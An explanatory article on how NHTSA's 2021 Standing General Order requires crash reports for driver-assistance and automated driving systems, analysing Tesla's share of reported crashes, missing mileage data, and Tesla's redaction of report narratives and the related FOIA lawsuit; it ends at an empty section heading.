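# Tesla and US crash reporting under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order

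## How a crash becomes a federal report

Standing General Order 2021-01 requires car makers, technology suppliers and operators of self-driving vehicles to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that oversees vehicle safety and recalls. NHTSA issued the order on 29 June 2021. It covers crashes in which a driver-assistance or self-driving system was in use at the time of the impact or shortly before. NHTSA publishes most of what the companies submit. Tesla files most of the reports on driver-assistance systems, so debate about the order tends to focus on Tesla.

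NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation and works under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale. Once vehicles are on sale, it collects information on crashes, investigates possible defects and can seek a recall. It does not have to wait for deaths before acting. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) cites a 1977 appeals court ruling that the Act exists to prevent serious injuries from known defects before they occur. Driving systems and their software count as "motor vehicle equipment" under the Act, so a flaw in how a system steers or keeps its driver alert can be a safety defect, just as a bad brake can.

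### Level 2 systems, automated driving systems and Tesla

NHTSA took the order's categories from SAE, an engineering standards body that grades driving automation by level. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must supervise at all times. An automated driving system (ADS) is a Level 3, 4 or 5 system, meant to do the whole driving task, at least on the roads and in the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain, or ODD). At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready as long as the car stays within its ODD, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. An ADS does not become a Level 2 system because a safety operator is in the car, and a prototype counts as an ADS if its maker intends the finished version to be one.

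Tesla has products in both categories. Private owners use Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and Tesla reports both as Level 2 systems. Tesla describes Full Self-Driving as a partial automation system that needs a fully attentive driver, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The robotaxi service counts as ADS. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opens the agency's review of a petition about speeding, describes the Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis as ADS vehicles. The Cybercab could hardly be Level 2, since the cars that Tesla put into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, as NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes. A Model Y crash belongs with the Level 2 reports if an owner was supervising Full Self-Driving,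 and with the ADS reports if the car was working as a robotaxi.

With an ADS, NHTSA is mostly concerned about the machine, including its sensors, its software and the limits of its operating domain. With Level 2, it is also concerned about the driver, who has to supervise a car that is doing most of the driving. NHTSA calls this division of responsibility "unconventional" and warns that drivers may rely on the system too much. Such misuse does not automatically excuse the manufacturer, because under US case law a failure that results from foreseeable misuse can still support a finding of defect.

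### Why NHTSA wanted the reports, and what power it used

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) lists how the agency learned of these crashes before the order: press coverage, questionnaires from vehicle owners, companies that contacted it voluntarily, and Early Warning Reporting, an older scheme under which manufacturers file safety data. The agency found these sources limited and generally inconsistent from one manufacturer to the next. It might never learn of a crash on a quiet road, even if news coverage had alerted it to a similar one within hours.

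Section 30166(g) of title 49 of the US Code already let NHTSA require any person, "by general or special order", to file reports or answer specific questions, so the agency did not have to write a regulation first. It now plans to turn the order into one. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it and serves with it, known as reporting entities. Drivers and independent dealers have no duties under it. The 2021 list of reporting entities included carmakers such as Tesla, General Motors and Toyota, and technology companies such as Waymo, Apple and NVIDIA. By May 2026 the list had 106 names.

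A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties. In 2021 the maximum was $22,992 per violation per day, up to $114,954,525 for a related series of violations. Annual adjustments had raised those figures to $27,874 and $139,356,994 by the end of 2024, according to NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. NHTSA can also refer a case to the Department of Justice, which can sue to force a company to comply.

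### From impact to public file

What follows is the procedure of 2021; NHTSA has since amended the order three times and relaxed several of these rules in 2025.

A federal report starts with a crash on a publicly accessible road in the United States. The Standing General Order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be part of a crash without touching anything, if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to a collision between others.

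The driving system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice responding to public comments, NHTSA defends the 30-second window because control takes time to pass between car and driver, and because drivers can be unsure whether they or the car are driving, which it calls "mode confusion". Braking hard normally switches off a Level 2 system. If only systems still running at the moment of impact counted, a company could leave out every crash in which the driver braked hard but too late, and those may well be the crashes in which the system had put the driver in danger.

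The 30-second window also takes in crashes that had little to do with the system. Someone who switches Autopilot off at a motorway exit and runs into a parked van twenty seconds later has had a reportable crash, if the outcome was serious enough. The reporting form's engagement field does not separate these crashes from the rest, since it records the most advanced system in use at any time during the window. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported a real case of override. The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is a separate federal body that investigates accidents. An override in the last 30 seconds before a crash does not take the crash outside the order. A report also does not settle whether the system or the driver was at fault.

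In 2021, a Level 2 crash was reportable if it led to a death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment or a tow-away, or if it involved a "vulnerable road user", which means anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. An air bag deployment or tow-away counted whichever vehicle it happened to. A Level 2 crash that met none of these criteria did not have to be reported, however badly the car had driven. If the crash involved an ADS, companies had to report it even when it met none of the criteria, on the fifteenth of the following month.

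A company has to report a crash that meets all these conditions only once it has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including vehicle data, press stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. The company need not have verified it. If a customer writes that Autopilot was on and that an ambulance took her to hospital, Tesla has notice of both, even if it doubts her. NHTSA explains that it wanted reports soon after the crash, "while the evidence is still fresh", and that a verification step would cause delay. Such a step would presumably also have given companies a reason to verify slowly. Without it, first reports can be thin or wrong. A company must pass on material new facts it receives, but it does not have to look for them, and it does not violate the order by failing to report a crash it never hears about.

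The 2021 order required a company to file its first report within one calendar day of receiving notice of a crash, counting weekends and holidays, and an updated report on the tenth day. If the company later received material new information, it had to file another update on the fifteenth of the following month. Companies with nothing to add had to file a monthly report confirming that.

Companies originally reported crashes by uploading a PDF form through NHTSA's recalls portal. In August 2021, NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the PDF with a web form but did not change the reporting criteria or deadlines. A company cannot edit a submitted report and must instead file a complete new version, so a single crash can have several entries. NHTSA published the first batch of data in June 2022 and promised monthly updates.

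### An invented crash

Suppose a Model Y owner is using Autopilot on a California highway on Friday 8 October 2021 when a van ahead brakes sharply. The owner brakes four seconds before the impact, which switches Autopilot off, but the Model Y still hits the van and deploys its air bag. The car wirelessly sends Tesla an alert that evening, with data showing that the air bag deployed and that Autopilot had been in use.

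Tesla now has notice of a crash it must report. The crash happened on a public road, Autopilot was on within the 30-second window, and an air bag deployed, which is a serious enough outcome by itself. The first report is due on Saturday 9 October and the updated one on Monday 18 October. On 27 October, a lawyer for the van's driver writes to Tesla, alleging that an ambulance took his client to hospital. Tesla has no independent confirmation, but the allegation is new and material, so another update is due on 15 November.

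If no air bag had deployed and the car had sent no alert, Tesla would have first learned of the crash from the lawyer's letter. If that letter also alleged that Autopilot was in use, the one-day deadline would have started on 27 October, and a report on 28 October, twenty days after the crash, would have been on time.

The public file would contain the reporting company, the make, model and model year of the car, the state, the type of road and the object that the car hit. Other facts would come through in a coarser form, or not at all:

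| Fact | What the public file shows |
|---|---|
| The crash happened on 8 October | October 2021 |
| Tesla had notice on the 8th and reported on the 9th | The month and year only |
| The car's 17-character identification number | The first 11 characters |
| Autopilot was on until four seconds before impact | A Level 2 system was engaged |
| The air bag inflated | Yes |
| The van's driver allegedly went to hospital | The highest injury severity alleged, once Tesla has updated the report |
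| Tesla learned of the crash from the car, then from a lawyer | The types of source |
| The names of the people involved | Nothing |

If the report mentions the driver's late braking at all, it does so in the narrative, a free-text account that is one of three fields a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Because the file's dates omit the day, someone working from the file alone cannot distinguish a report that Tesla filed overnight from one that it filed two weeks late in the same month. Anyone who counts rows will also overcount crashes, because this one has three versions of its report, though they share a report number and NHTSA adds a code that links entries about the same incident.

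### What NHTSA does with the reports

NHTSA describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and says it did not design the order to compare companies' technology. Staff read the reports to find individual crashes that merit a closer look and patterns across several crashes. They can then ask the company for more data or send a special crash investigation team. If a defect seems possible, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis. The process can end in a recall.

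A few crash reports can be enough for NHTSA to open an investigation. In October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and similar conditions, based on four crashes reported under the order. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Transport Topics reported that this step could give the agency a basis for seeking a recall.

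General Order reports were only part of the evidence when NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025. The investigation concerns traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, chiefly running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes, and covers an estimated 2.88 million cars. NHTSA had counted 58 incidents, 44 from owners' complaints and 14 from General Order and media reports. Only three of the complaints involved a crash. The other 14 incidents included eleven crashes, and the agency listed eleven General Order reports by number. In six of those reports, a Tesla had entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those six crashes caused injuries.

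Most of the incidents came from complaints, while most of the crashes came from reports under the General Order. The reporting criteria make this unsurprising, since a Tesla that runs a red light and hits nothing does not trigger a report, and NHTSA depends on the owner to complain. Several incidents had happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the agency that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to address the problem there.

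By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla, the evidence had grown to 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 General Order reports. In the letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA demanded much more information than the General Order's reporting form requires. For every crash, it wanted a timeline beginning 30 seconds before the first violation, with the system's warnings and the driver's inputs, and Tesla's assessment of whether an attentive driver could have stepped in. It also demanded the number of miles the cars had driven each month with Full Self-Driving engaged, which companies do not have to include in General Order crash reports.

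## Tesla's share of reported crashes and what it can show

Tesla accounted for about 70% of the Level 2 crashes in NHTSA's first data release and now accounts for about 85%. These figures are reasonably reliable as shares of reports, but outsiders cannot use them to calculate crash rates, because carmakers differ in how many of their crashes they learn of and none has to report how far its cars drive with the system on.

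### The counts since 2022

NHTSA's first report, published in June 2022, covered 392 Level 2 crashes reported by 12 companies. *NHTSA Shares ADAS Crash Data* (Nedelea, 2022) lists 273 crashes for Tesla, or 69.6% of the total, 90 for Honda and 10 for Subaru. The companies had supplied an injury severity for only 98 of the 392 crashes, and six of those were fatal. NHTSA knew of a seventh fatal crash but left it off its chart because the crash report did not state which kind of system the car had.

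Most later totals come from journalists. In 2023 the Washington Post found 736 Tesla crashes since 2019, 17 of them fatal, according to InsideEVs' *Dark Side Of Tesla Autopilot*. In December 2024 Reuters put the total at more than 1,500, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2024). In January 2025 the total was over 1,600, more than four in five of all Level 2 crashes, according to NPR's *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025). By August 2025 it was over 2,300, according to Hawkins's *Tesla is dragging its feet in reporting FSD and Autopilot crashes*, which attributed the number to NHTSA. Firstpost's *Trump trying to kill crash reporting rule for self-driving cars* (2024) gave Tesla about 40 of the 45 fatal crashes on file, while Hawkins gave it 40 of 43. A running total should not fall, so the two counts presumably treated duplicate or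 incomplete reports differently. Tesla's share of the fatal crashes was roughly nine in ten on either count.

The most recent totals come from Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Electrek is a persistent critic of Tesla and has called the company's secrecy about crashes "indefensible", but its counting method looks sound. *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) merges NHTSA's current file with the archive, keeps only the latest version of each report and picks out Tesla's Level 2 crashes. As of July 2026, this gave a total of 3,763 crashes, about 85% of the industry's total. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* puts the number at close to 4,000 by mid-October, with the share unchanged.

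Most of the growth came in 2025 and 2026. Tesla's crash counts for January to June were 180 in 2022, 261 in 2023, 269 in 2024, 476 in 2025 and 826 in 2026. The 73% rise in 2026 came even though, since June 2025, a Level 2 crash has no longer been reportable solely because a vehicle was towed away. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes for July 2026, up from 135 in March. Counts for the latest months are always incomplete. One new NHTSA file added 139 crashes to a May total that Electrek had treated as final.

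NHTSA's forecast allows a rough check on these figures. In May 2026 NHTSA expected 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year from all makers, which it described as consistent with what it had been receiving. If Tesla had 236 crashes every month and accounted for 85% of the industry's crashes, the industry's total would be about 3,300 a year.

Four of the July crashes were fatal, and Lambert counted seven deaths in them. Three people died in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, when a Model 3 turning left failed to yield to a motorcycle. The reporting form records the highest injury severity in a crash, not the number of people hurt, so a count of fatal crashes is lower than a count of deaths. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that an investigation had identified three more fatal crashes. These may already be in the totals, since identifying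 a crash can mean finding out which accident an existing report describes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to Tesla, extended the series to September, reporting 950 Tesla crashes with air bag deployments in nine months, 536 of them on highways.

### Missing crashes and missing miles

The number of crashes a maker reports is the product of three quantities:

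reported crashes = miles driven with the system on × crashes per mile × share of those crashes that the maker learns of

Only the left-hand side is public. The middle term on the right is the one that people want to know.

Manufacturers differ greatly in how much they learn about crashes. After a serious crash, a Tesla normally sends the company data over its wireless connection, including whether Autopilot was on. Many other makers have much less of this data, known as telematics, and may depend on a customer to complain and to mention that the system was in use. If the customer says only that the car hit a barrier, and the car recorded nothing about the system, the maker may have no reason to file a report. NHTSA has warned since 2022 that a maker with good telematics may report more crashes simply because it learns of more, and that nobody should treat the reports as a representative sample.

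The missing mileage is what statisticians call exposure. Companies do not even have to report how many equipped vehicles they have sold, which would allow a rough estimate of mileage.

Take two invented makers. Maker A learns of 90% of its reportable crashes and reports 1,350. Maker B learns of 15% and reports 225. A's share of the reports is 86%, close to Tesla's real one, yet each maker has had 1,500 crashes (1,350 ÷ 0.9 and 225 ÷ 0.15). B's customers drove 3 billion miles with the system on, which works out at 0.5 crashes per million miles. A's rate depends on a mileage that nobody outside the company knows:

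| A's miles with the system on | A's crashes per million miles | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.0 | Double |
| 3 billion | 0.5 | Equal |
| 6 billion | 0.25 | Half |

The public file would look the same in all three cases.

With 85% of reported crashes, Tesla reports 5.7 for every one reported by all other makers combined. If Tesla and the other makers learned of the same fraction of their crashes, and their customers drove the same number of Level 2 miles, Tesla's crash rate would be 5.7 times theirs. If Tesla instead learned of three times the fraction that the others did, and its customers drove twice as many miles, the two rates would be nearly equal. Electrek believes that Tesla has more driver-assistance miles than any other maker, and concedes that a higher crash count is therefore "not necessarily a problem."

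The same crash can appear more than once in the data because companies file updates and because the original rules could require both a carmaker and its supplier to report it. These duplicates are a smaller problem, since users can merge most of them using NHTSA's incident codes, although the matching can fail when a vehicle number is missing or mistyped.

A bigger difficulty is that a crash is reportable no matter who caused it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from EA22002, the defect investigation into Autopilot that NHTSA closed in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how agency staff sorted 510 Tesla incidents gathered through the General Order between August 2022 and August 2023. They worked mainly from Tesla's narratives, with video and logs for some incidents.

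| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's front struck something in its path | 68 | 4 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 92 | 0 |
| Driver overrode the steering, perhaps unknowingly | 56 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta crash | 60 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 82 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 50 | 4 |
| Indeterminate | 65 | 1 |

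NHTSA excluded 132 of the 510 crashes, about a quarter, because another vehicle was at fault or because Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on. It excluded eight of the 14 fatal crashes on the same grounds. The count of 14 was accurate under the order's criteria but a poor guide to how often Autopilot had contributed to a death.

The file also omits crashes that driving systems prevented, as one expert pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Most driver-assist crashes involved Teslas, new data show* (2022). In the same article, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the first release a "fruit bowl" of data that even experts would struggle to interpret.

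### Does better data explain Tesla's share?

Tesla's defenders say that telematics largely explains the company's share of reported crashes. Rohan Patel, a former Tesla vice president, told NPR that "erroneous data that lacks context" was confusing the public and that the true rate of incidents was "quite low". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed at a shareholder meeting in 2024 that Full Self-Driving was already safer per mile than human driving. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who used to study these reports as an adviser at NHTSA, said she had never seen data suggesting that Teslas were safer than human drivers. The General Order counts cannot show who is right about safety, but they can be used to partly test the claim about telematics.

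NHTSA examined the claim in EA22002 and found that Tesla's telematics also miss some crashes. The car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send its data, and Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off an air bag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the pedestrian-protection bonnet. Air bags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot on that telematics had not reported to Tesla, and concluded that Tesla never learns of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones.

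The 18% figure makes the gap in reportable crashes look wider than it is, because most crashes without an air bag deployment are minor, and minor Level 2 crashes are usually not reportable. Tesla probably still misses some reportable crashes, such as those in which a car knocks down a pedestrian at low speed, but nothing in EA22002 suggests that it misses as many as a maker that waits for complaints.

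NHTSA stated that telematics "do not fully account for the difference" between Tesla's crash reports and those of other makers. It did not estimate how much of the difference they explain, so they could explain most of it. The agency based its finding of a defect on what had happened in the individual crashes rather than on this difference.

Fatal crashes provide a better test of whether Tesla's lead comes mainly from better data. A fatal crash brings police, reporters and often lawyers, so a maker without telematics should hear of a larger part of its fatal crashes than of its air bag crashes. If better data were the main reason for the lead, Tesla's share of reported fatal crashes should be smaller than its share of all reported crashes. Instead, Tesla accounted for roughly nine in ten of the fatal crashes and more than eight in ten of all crashes.

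This is evidence against the defence, but it is not conclusive. A maker has to learn that its system was on as well as that somebody died, and police and press often do not find out whether the system was on. Electrek has matched nine fatal Tesla reports to accidents whose public accounts had not mentioned driver assistance. In Moraine, Ohio, where a motorcyclist died, every news outlet described the car only as a sedan. If a car without telematics had been in that crash, its maker might never have filed a report. Other makers also had only three to five fatal crashes on file, and five more unreported ones would be enough to lower Tesla's share to about 80%.

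Some deaths may also be missing from Tesla's reports. Its cars can report that an air bag went off, but not reliably that someone was hurt, and Electrek found the injury severity marked "Unknown" in the vast majority of Tesla's reports. Even complete counts of fatal crashes would not make up for the missing mileage data. If Tesla's customers drive most of the Level 2 miles in the country, they will have most of the fatal crashes even at average risk. Telematics probably explain a good part of Tesla's share of reported crashes, but the counts don't show how much of the rest comes from heavier use and how much from greater danger.

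### Attempts at a fair comparison

Researchers have mostly concluded that the General Order data cannot support a comparison of crash rates. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, states that without miles or hours of use "researchers cannot calculate or compare crash rates from NHTSA data". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues similarly from measurement theory that the order is good for noticing incidents, but that comparing risk would require a model of how much, and in what surroundings, each system drives.

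Researchers can study what kinds of crash happen, rather than how often, without mileage data. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) merges 2,703 General Order records for both types of system, uses clustering to group similar crashes, and searches for features that tend to occur together. The reporting bias remains, because crashes that set off air bags are more likely to be in the data.

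EA22002 is a similar but more thorough effort. NHTSA sent questions to Tesla and other makers, tested cars, and reconstructed crashes from video and vehicle logs, instead of making what it called "a simplistic crash rate comparison". For 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in front of it, the staff could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and at least ten in 19. NHTSA also compared how the systems keep drivers engaged and where they can be used. It judged Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely.

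This is evidence that Autopilot left drivers too disengaged before the December 2023 recall. But it concerns older software and does not show how much more often Teslas crashed than other cars with Level 2 systems.

Motorhead tried to estimate the crash rate, or at least whether it was rising, by comparing growth in NHTSA's crash counts with growth in the miles that Tesla publishes for Full Self-Driving. Between January and September 2026, air bag crashes rose by 160% on highways and by 186% on other roads compared with a year earlier, faster than the miles did. The crashes and miles do not quite match, because the miles are for Full Self-Driving only, while the crashes include those on Autopilot, since Tesla withholds the software version from the public file. The year-earlier months also straddle the rule change of June 2025. Even a real increase in the crash rate would not by itself show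 that the system is "less safe than humans", as the title says.

Tesla has the crash and mileage data that could help fill the gap, and for years its safety reports have given the average distance between crashes with and without its driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla's own data confirms Autopilot safety regressed in 2025* (2025) objects that Tesla gives neither the number of crashes nor the miles behind these averages, and counts only crashes in which an air bag or other restraint fired. That definition could leave out some serious crashes. NPR describes a crash near Seattle in April 2024 in which a Model S with Full Self-Driving on ran over and killed a motorcyclist in slow traffic and suffered only minor damage. If no restraint fired, the crash would not count in Tesla's average.

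The choice of benchmark is a separate problem. Tesla says it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, because these are closest in severity to the "major collisions" it tracks among its own cars. A car can need a tow even if no air bag deployed, so the comparison depends heavily on how well Tesla adjusts for the difference. Goodall gives other reasons why national rates are an imperfect benchmark, including the age of the vehicles and the roads they use.

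Tesla's executives have nonetheless used such figures to make strong safety claims. A letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office quotes a Tesla finance chief who reportedly called Full Self-Driving "10x safer" than a human driver, and a chart in which Elon Musk promised "85% less crashes". Outsiders cannot check either number. Even if both were right, they would compare Tesla only with ordinary driving. Finding out whether a Tesla on Autopilot crashes more often than a Ford or a Honda using its own Level 2 system would require the same figures from Ford and Honda.

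### NHTSA's refusal to collect mileage

NHTSA could require every maker to report fleet mileage and miles travelled, and it considered doing so in the spring of 2026, when it was seeking approval to continue the General Order for three more years. It received fourteen public comments and, in its May 2026 response, declined to add either figure.

Its notice does not attribute the mileage request to any particular commenter. It lists the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, among those who wanted changes to the reporting requirements, along with the Virginia and Texas transportation departments and a carmakers' association. It also lists the institute and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports among the commenters who raised the public availability of the data or its accuracy and completeness. Consumer Reports was also among those with concerns about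 the order's definitions of a crash and of notice.

The agency said it refused because mileage reporting would add to the companies' work and change the focus of the order, which it does not intend for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. NHTSA also pointed out that it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation, as it did when it wrote to Tesla about traffic violations in December 2025.

The argument about workload is weak in Tesla's case because, according to EA22002, Tesla's telematics already add up the fleet's miles. It is stronger for makers whose cars send back little data, since they may not know how far customers drive with the system on. Those makers are also likely to miss most of their crashes, so publishing mileage alone could mislead. Suppose the invented makers A and B had equally safe systems, each had driven 3 billion miles, and NHTSA published those totals beside the crash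 reports. A would have 450 reported crashes per billion miles and B only 75. A fair comparison would also need an estimate of unreported crashes, perhaps from police records or insurance claims.

NHTSA told commenters that if it proposes its planned regulation, they may have another chance to argue about what the order should cover.

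## What Tesla withholds and what it reported late

Tesla blacks out the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD) in the public versions of nearly all its Level 2 crash reports. NHTSA's staff can still read these fields. Tesla also reported some crashes months after they happened, and NHTSA has been investigating the delays since August 2025.

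### How a company keeps part of a report secret

Those three fields are the only ones a company may claim as confidential business information (CBI) under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the versions before and after it. NHTSA expressly told companies that it would publish the rest of the form, except personal details, because police and public crash databases already make that kind of information widely available.

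To claim confidentiality, a company follows Part 512, a general NHTSA regulation. The agency explained the steps to Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter about late reports. A company sends NHTSA's chief counsel a certificate, a letter giving its reasons, a complete copy of the text with brackets around each item it wants to protect, and a public copy with those items removed. The General Order calls for narrow claims, so a company worried about one technical detail should bracket only that detail and leave the rest of the narrative readable.

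But a company can also mark the whole narrative as confidential business information (CBI). A properly filed claim, however broad, keeps the text hidden unless and until NHTSA's chief counsel rejects it. In May 2026 the agency told commenters that the law forbids it to release CBI to third parties, including state governments. That is a good reason to protect information that qualifies as CBI, but the chief counsel decides what qualifies and could reject a claim to an entire narrative. NHTSA has "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, with few exceptions, according to a 2026 court ruling.

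The request for narrow confidentiality claims has had almost no effect on Tesla. Electrek found that the company had withheld the narrative from 99.9% of its reports, including crashes from every year since 2019. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives.

### Tesla's reasons and the Washington Post lawsuit

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated 21 November, covers the company's answers to NHTSA's questions about late reporting, not the redactions in its crash reports. Tesla argues that publishing the answers would show competitors how its technology works, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates incidents. It adds that "nefarious actors" could use the material to "smear Tesla's brand", and that NHTSA has long kept such information confidential.

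In a *Request for Confidential Treatment* from December 2025, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep data on 22 crashes reported under the General Order confidential. It made the same request for eight crashes in March 2026. In both cases, NHTSA had requested the data separately from the crash reports.

Tesla defended the redaction of the reports in court. The Washington Post sued NHTSA in May 2024 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The case went to Judge Tanya Chutkan in Washington, according to Law360. Tesla joined NHTSA in opposing release, arguing in a filing quoted by Electrek that it "would suffer financial and economic harm". It said competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming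 public* reports that Tesla also said competitors might work out how many crashes involved each system.

The argument about efficacy is weaker because Tesla does not publish the miles driven on each software version. A competitor who knew that one version had 40 crashes and the next had 60 would still not know which was safer. The narratives could be more useful to a competitor, since a series of them might show which situations the software handles badly and when Tesla fixed them. But drivers, researchers and Tesla's customers also have an interest in knowing this. Electrek argues that a company testing software on public roads should not be able to hide what the software did when somebody died. It wants Tesla to stop redacting narratives and versions, and NHTSA to stop accepting the redactions.

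On 25 March 2026 the court ruled mostly for Tesla on the most important fields (summarised in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions*, 2026). It held that NHTSA may withhold Tesla's software versions and narratives under Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. The Post had pointed out that Tesla owners can see individual data points, such as those on the car's touch screen, but the court held that this did not make the combined data public. The court also considered how Tesla itself treats the information rather than how the industry does, so the openness of Ford and Honda did not count against Tesla.

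The court found that NHTSA's record of granting Tesla's requests had given the company a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The agency's past leniency thus helped to justify keeping the same information secret in future. A chief counsel who now wanted narrower claims would presumably have to give Tesla clear warning.

The Post had more success with the other data. The court held that NHTSA had not justified its redaction of other manufacturers' information, because a company's request for secrecy does not by itself prove that it keeps the information private. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown that disclosing Tesla's ODD data would cause harm. That left a factual dispute to resolve. In October 2026, Electrek still described Tesla as redacting the ODD field on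 virtually all its reports.

The court also asked for more information about the exact crash locations, which NHTSA had withheld to protect people's privacy. It called that privacy interest at most "barely greater than de minimis." If NHTSA had to release addresses and coordinates, outsiders could identify many more of the crashes in Tesla's reports.

### Matching redacted reports to known crashes

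Reporters already identify some crashes without exact locations. A redacted Tesla report still gives the city, month, time of day, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. Electrek's staff convert the time from UTC to local time and compare it with the time police gave for a known accident. They then check that the city, car and fatal outcome match, and that no other crash that month fits. If another does, they cannot tell which crash the report describes.

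Popa (2026) notes in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons why two Model 3s had stopped in freeway lanes before they were hit. In Lake Mary, Florida, a 43-year-old man died when a lorry hit his car from behind on Interstate 4. State troopers said they could not explain why the car had been standing in a live lane. Electrek matched the crash to a Tesla report that listed driver assistance as "verified engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. Weeks later, another 2020 Model 3 was standing in a freeway lane in Mesa, Arizona, at three in the morning when a vehicle hit it from behind and killed its driver. The report on that crash also listed an engaged system and a speed of zero.

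Without the narrative, a reader cannot tell whether the system braked for something that was not there, the system stopped the car because the driver no longer responded to its warnings, or the driver braked. In the first case the system probably contributed to the death, while in the second it may have been doing what Tesla designed it to do after a medical emergency. The match shows that the system was on during the 30-second window, which police and press had not reported, but it does not show that the system caused the crash. In EA22002, NHTSA's staff set aside more than half of the fatal crashes they sorted.

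Electrek sometimes infers more than the public fields can prove. It thinks a crash in Batavia, Illinois, points to Full Self-Driving because the Model Y was turning left at an intersection with its driver-assistance system engaged. This is plausible, since steering through intersections is normally a Full Self-Driving function, but only the withheld version field could confirm it. The method also depends on local news coverage, so the matched crashes are not a representative sample of Tesla's fatal crashes.

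The matches have still added facts to the public record. In Clute, Texas, where police suspected a medical episode, Tesla's report gave a previously unpublished speed of 104 mph. Nobody had publicly linked any of the four fatal crashes of July 2026 to driver assistance before Lambert wrote about them. Using the same method, Electrek noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from NHTSA's file, then found it in the next release.

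### Does Tesla disclose only what helps it?

Electrek accuses Tesla of releasing crash details that favour the company and sealing those that do not. Its example is a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, in which a Model 3 ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving assistance system had been engaged, and NHTSA opened a special crash investigation. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on self-driving, then gave Tesla's account on X, writing that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the driver was still pressing the pedal after the crash.

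Tesla published this account within days. It describes what the driver and the car did, which crash narratives normally cover and Tesla keeps secret in nearly all its Level 2 reports. The account may well be true. Campbell reported an NTSB finding that a driver overrode Full Self-Driving before a fatal crash, which seems to be this one.

One case does not prove that Tesla has a policy of publishing crash data only when they help it. In Katy, Tesla was answering a driver who had publicly implicated the system, whereas in Lake Mary nobody had mentioned driver assistance, so there was no accusation to answer. A better test would be a crash in which the public blamed the system and Tesla's data supported the accusation. If Tesla published those data as quickly, the charge would fail, but Electrek gives no such example. Katy does show that Tesla does not always consider pedal positions and speeds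 too sensitive to publish. That could matter in later lawsuits, because confidentiality under FOIA depends partly on whether a company customarily keeps the information private.

### The robotaxi narratives

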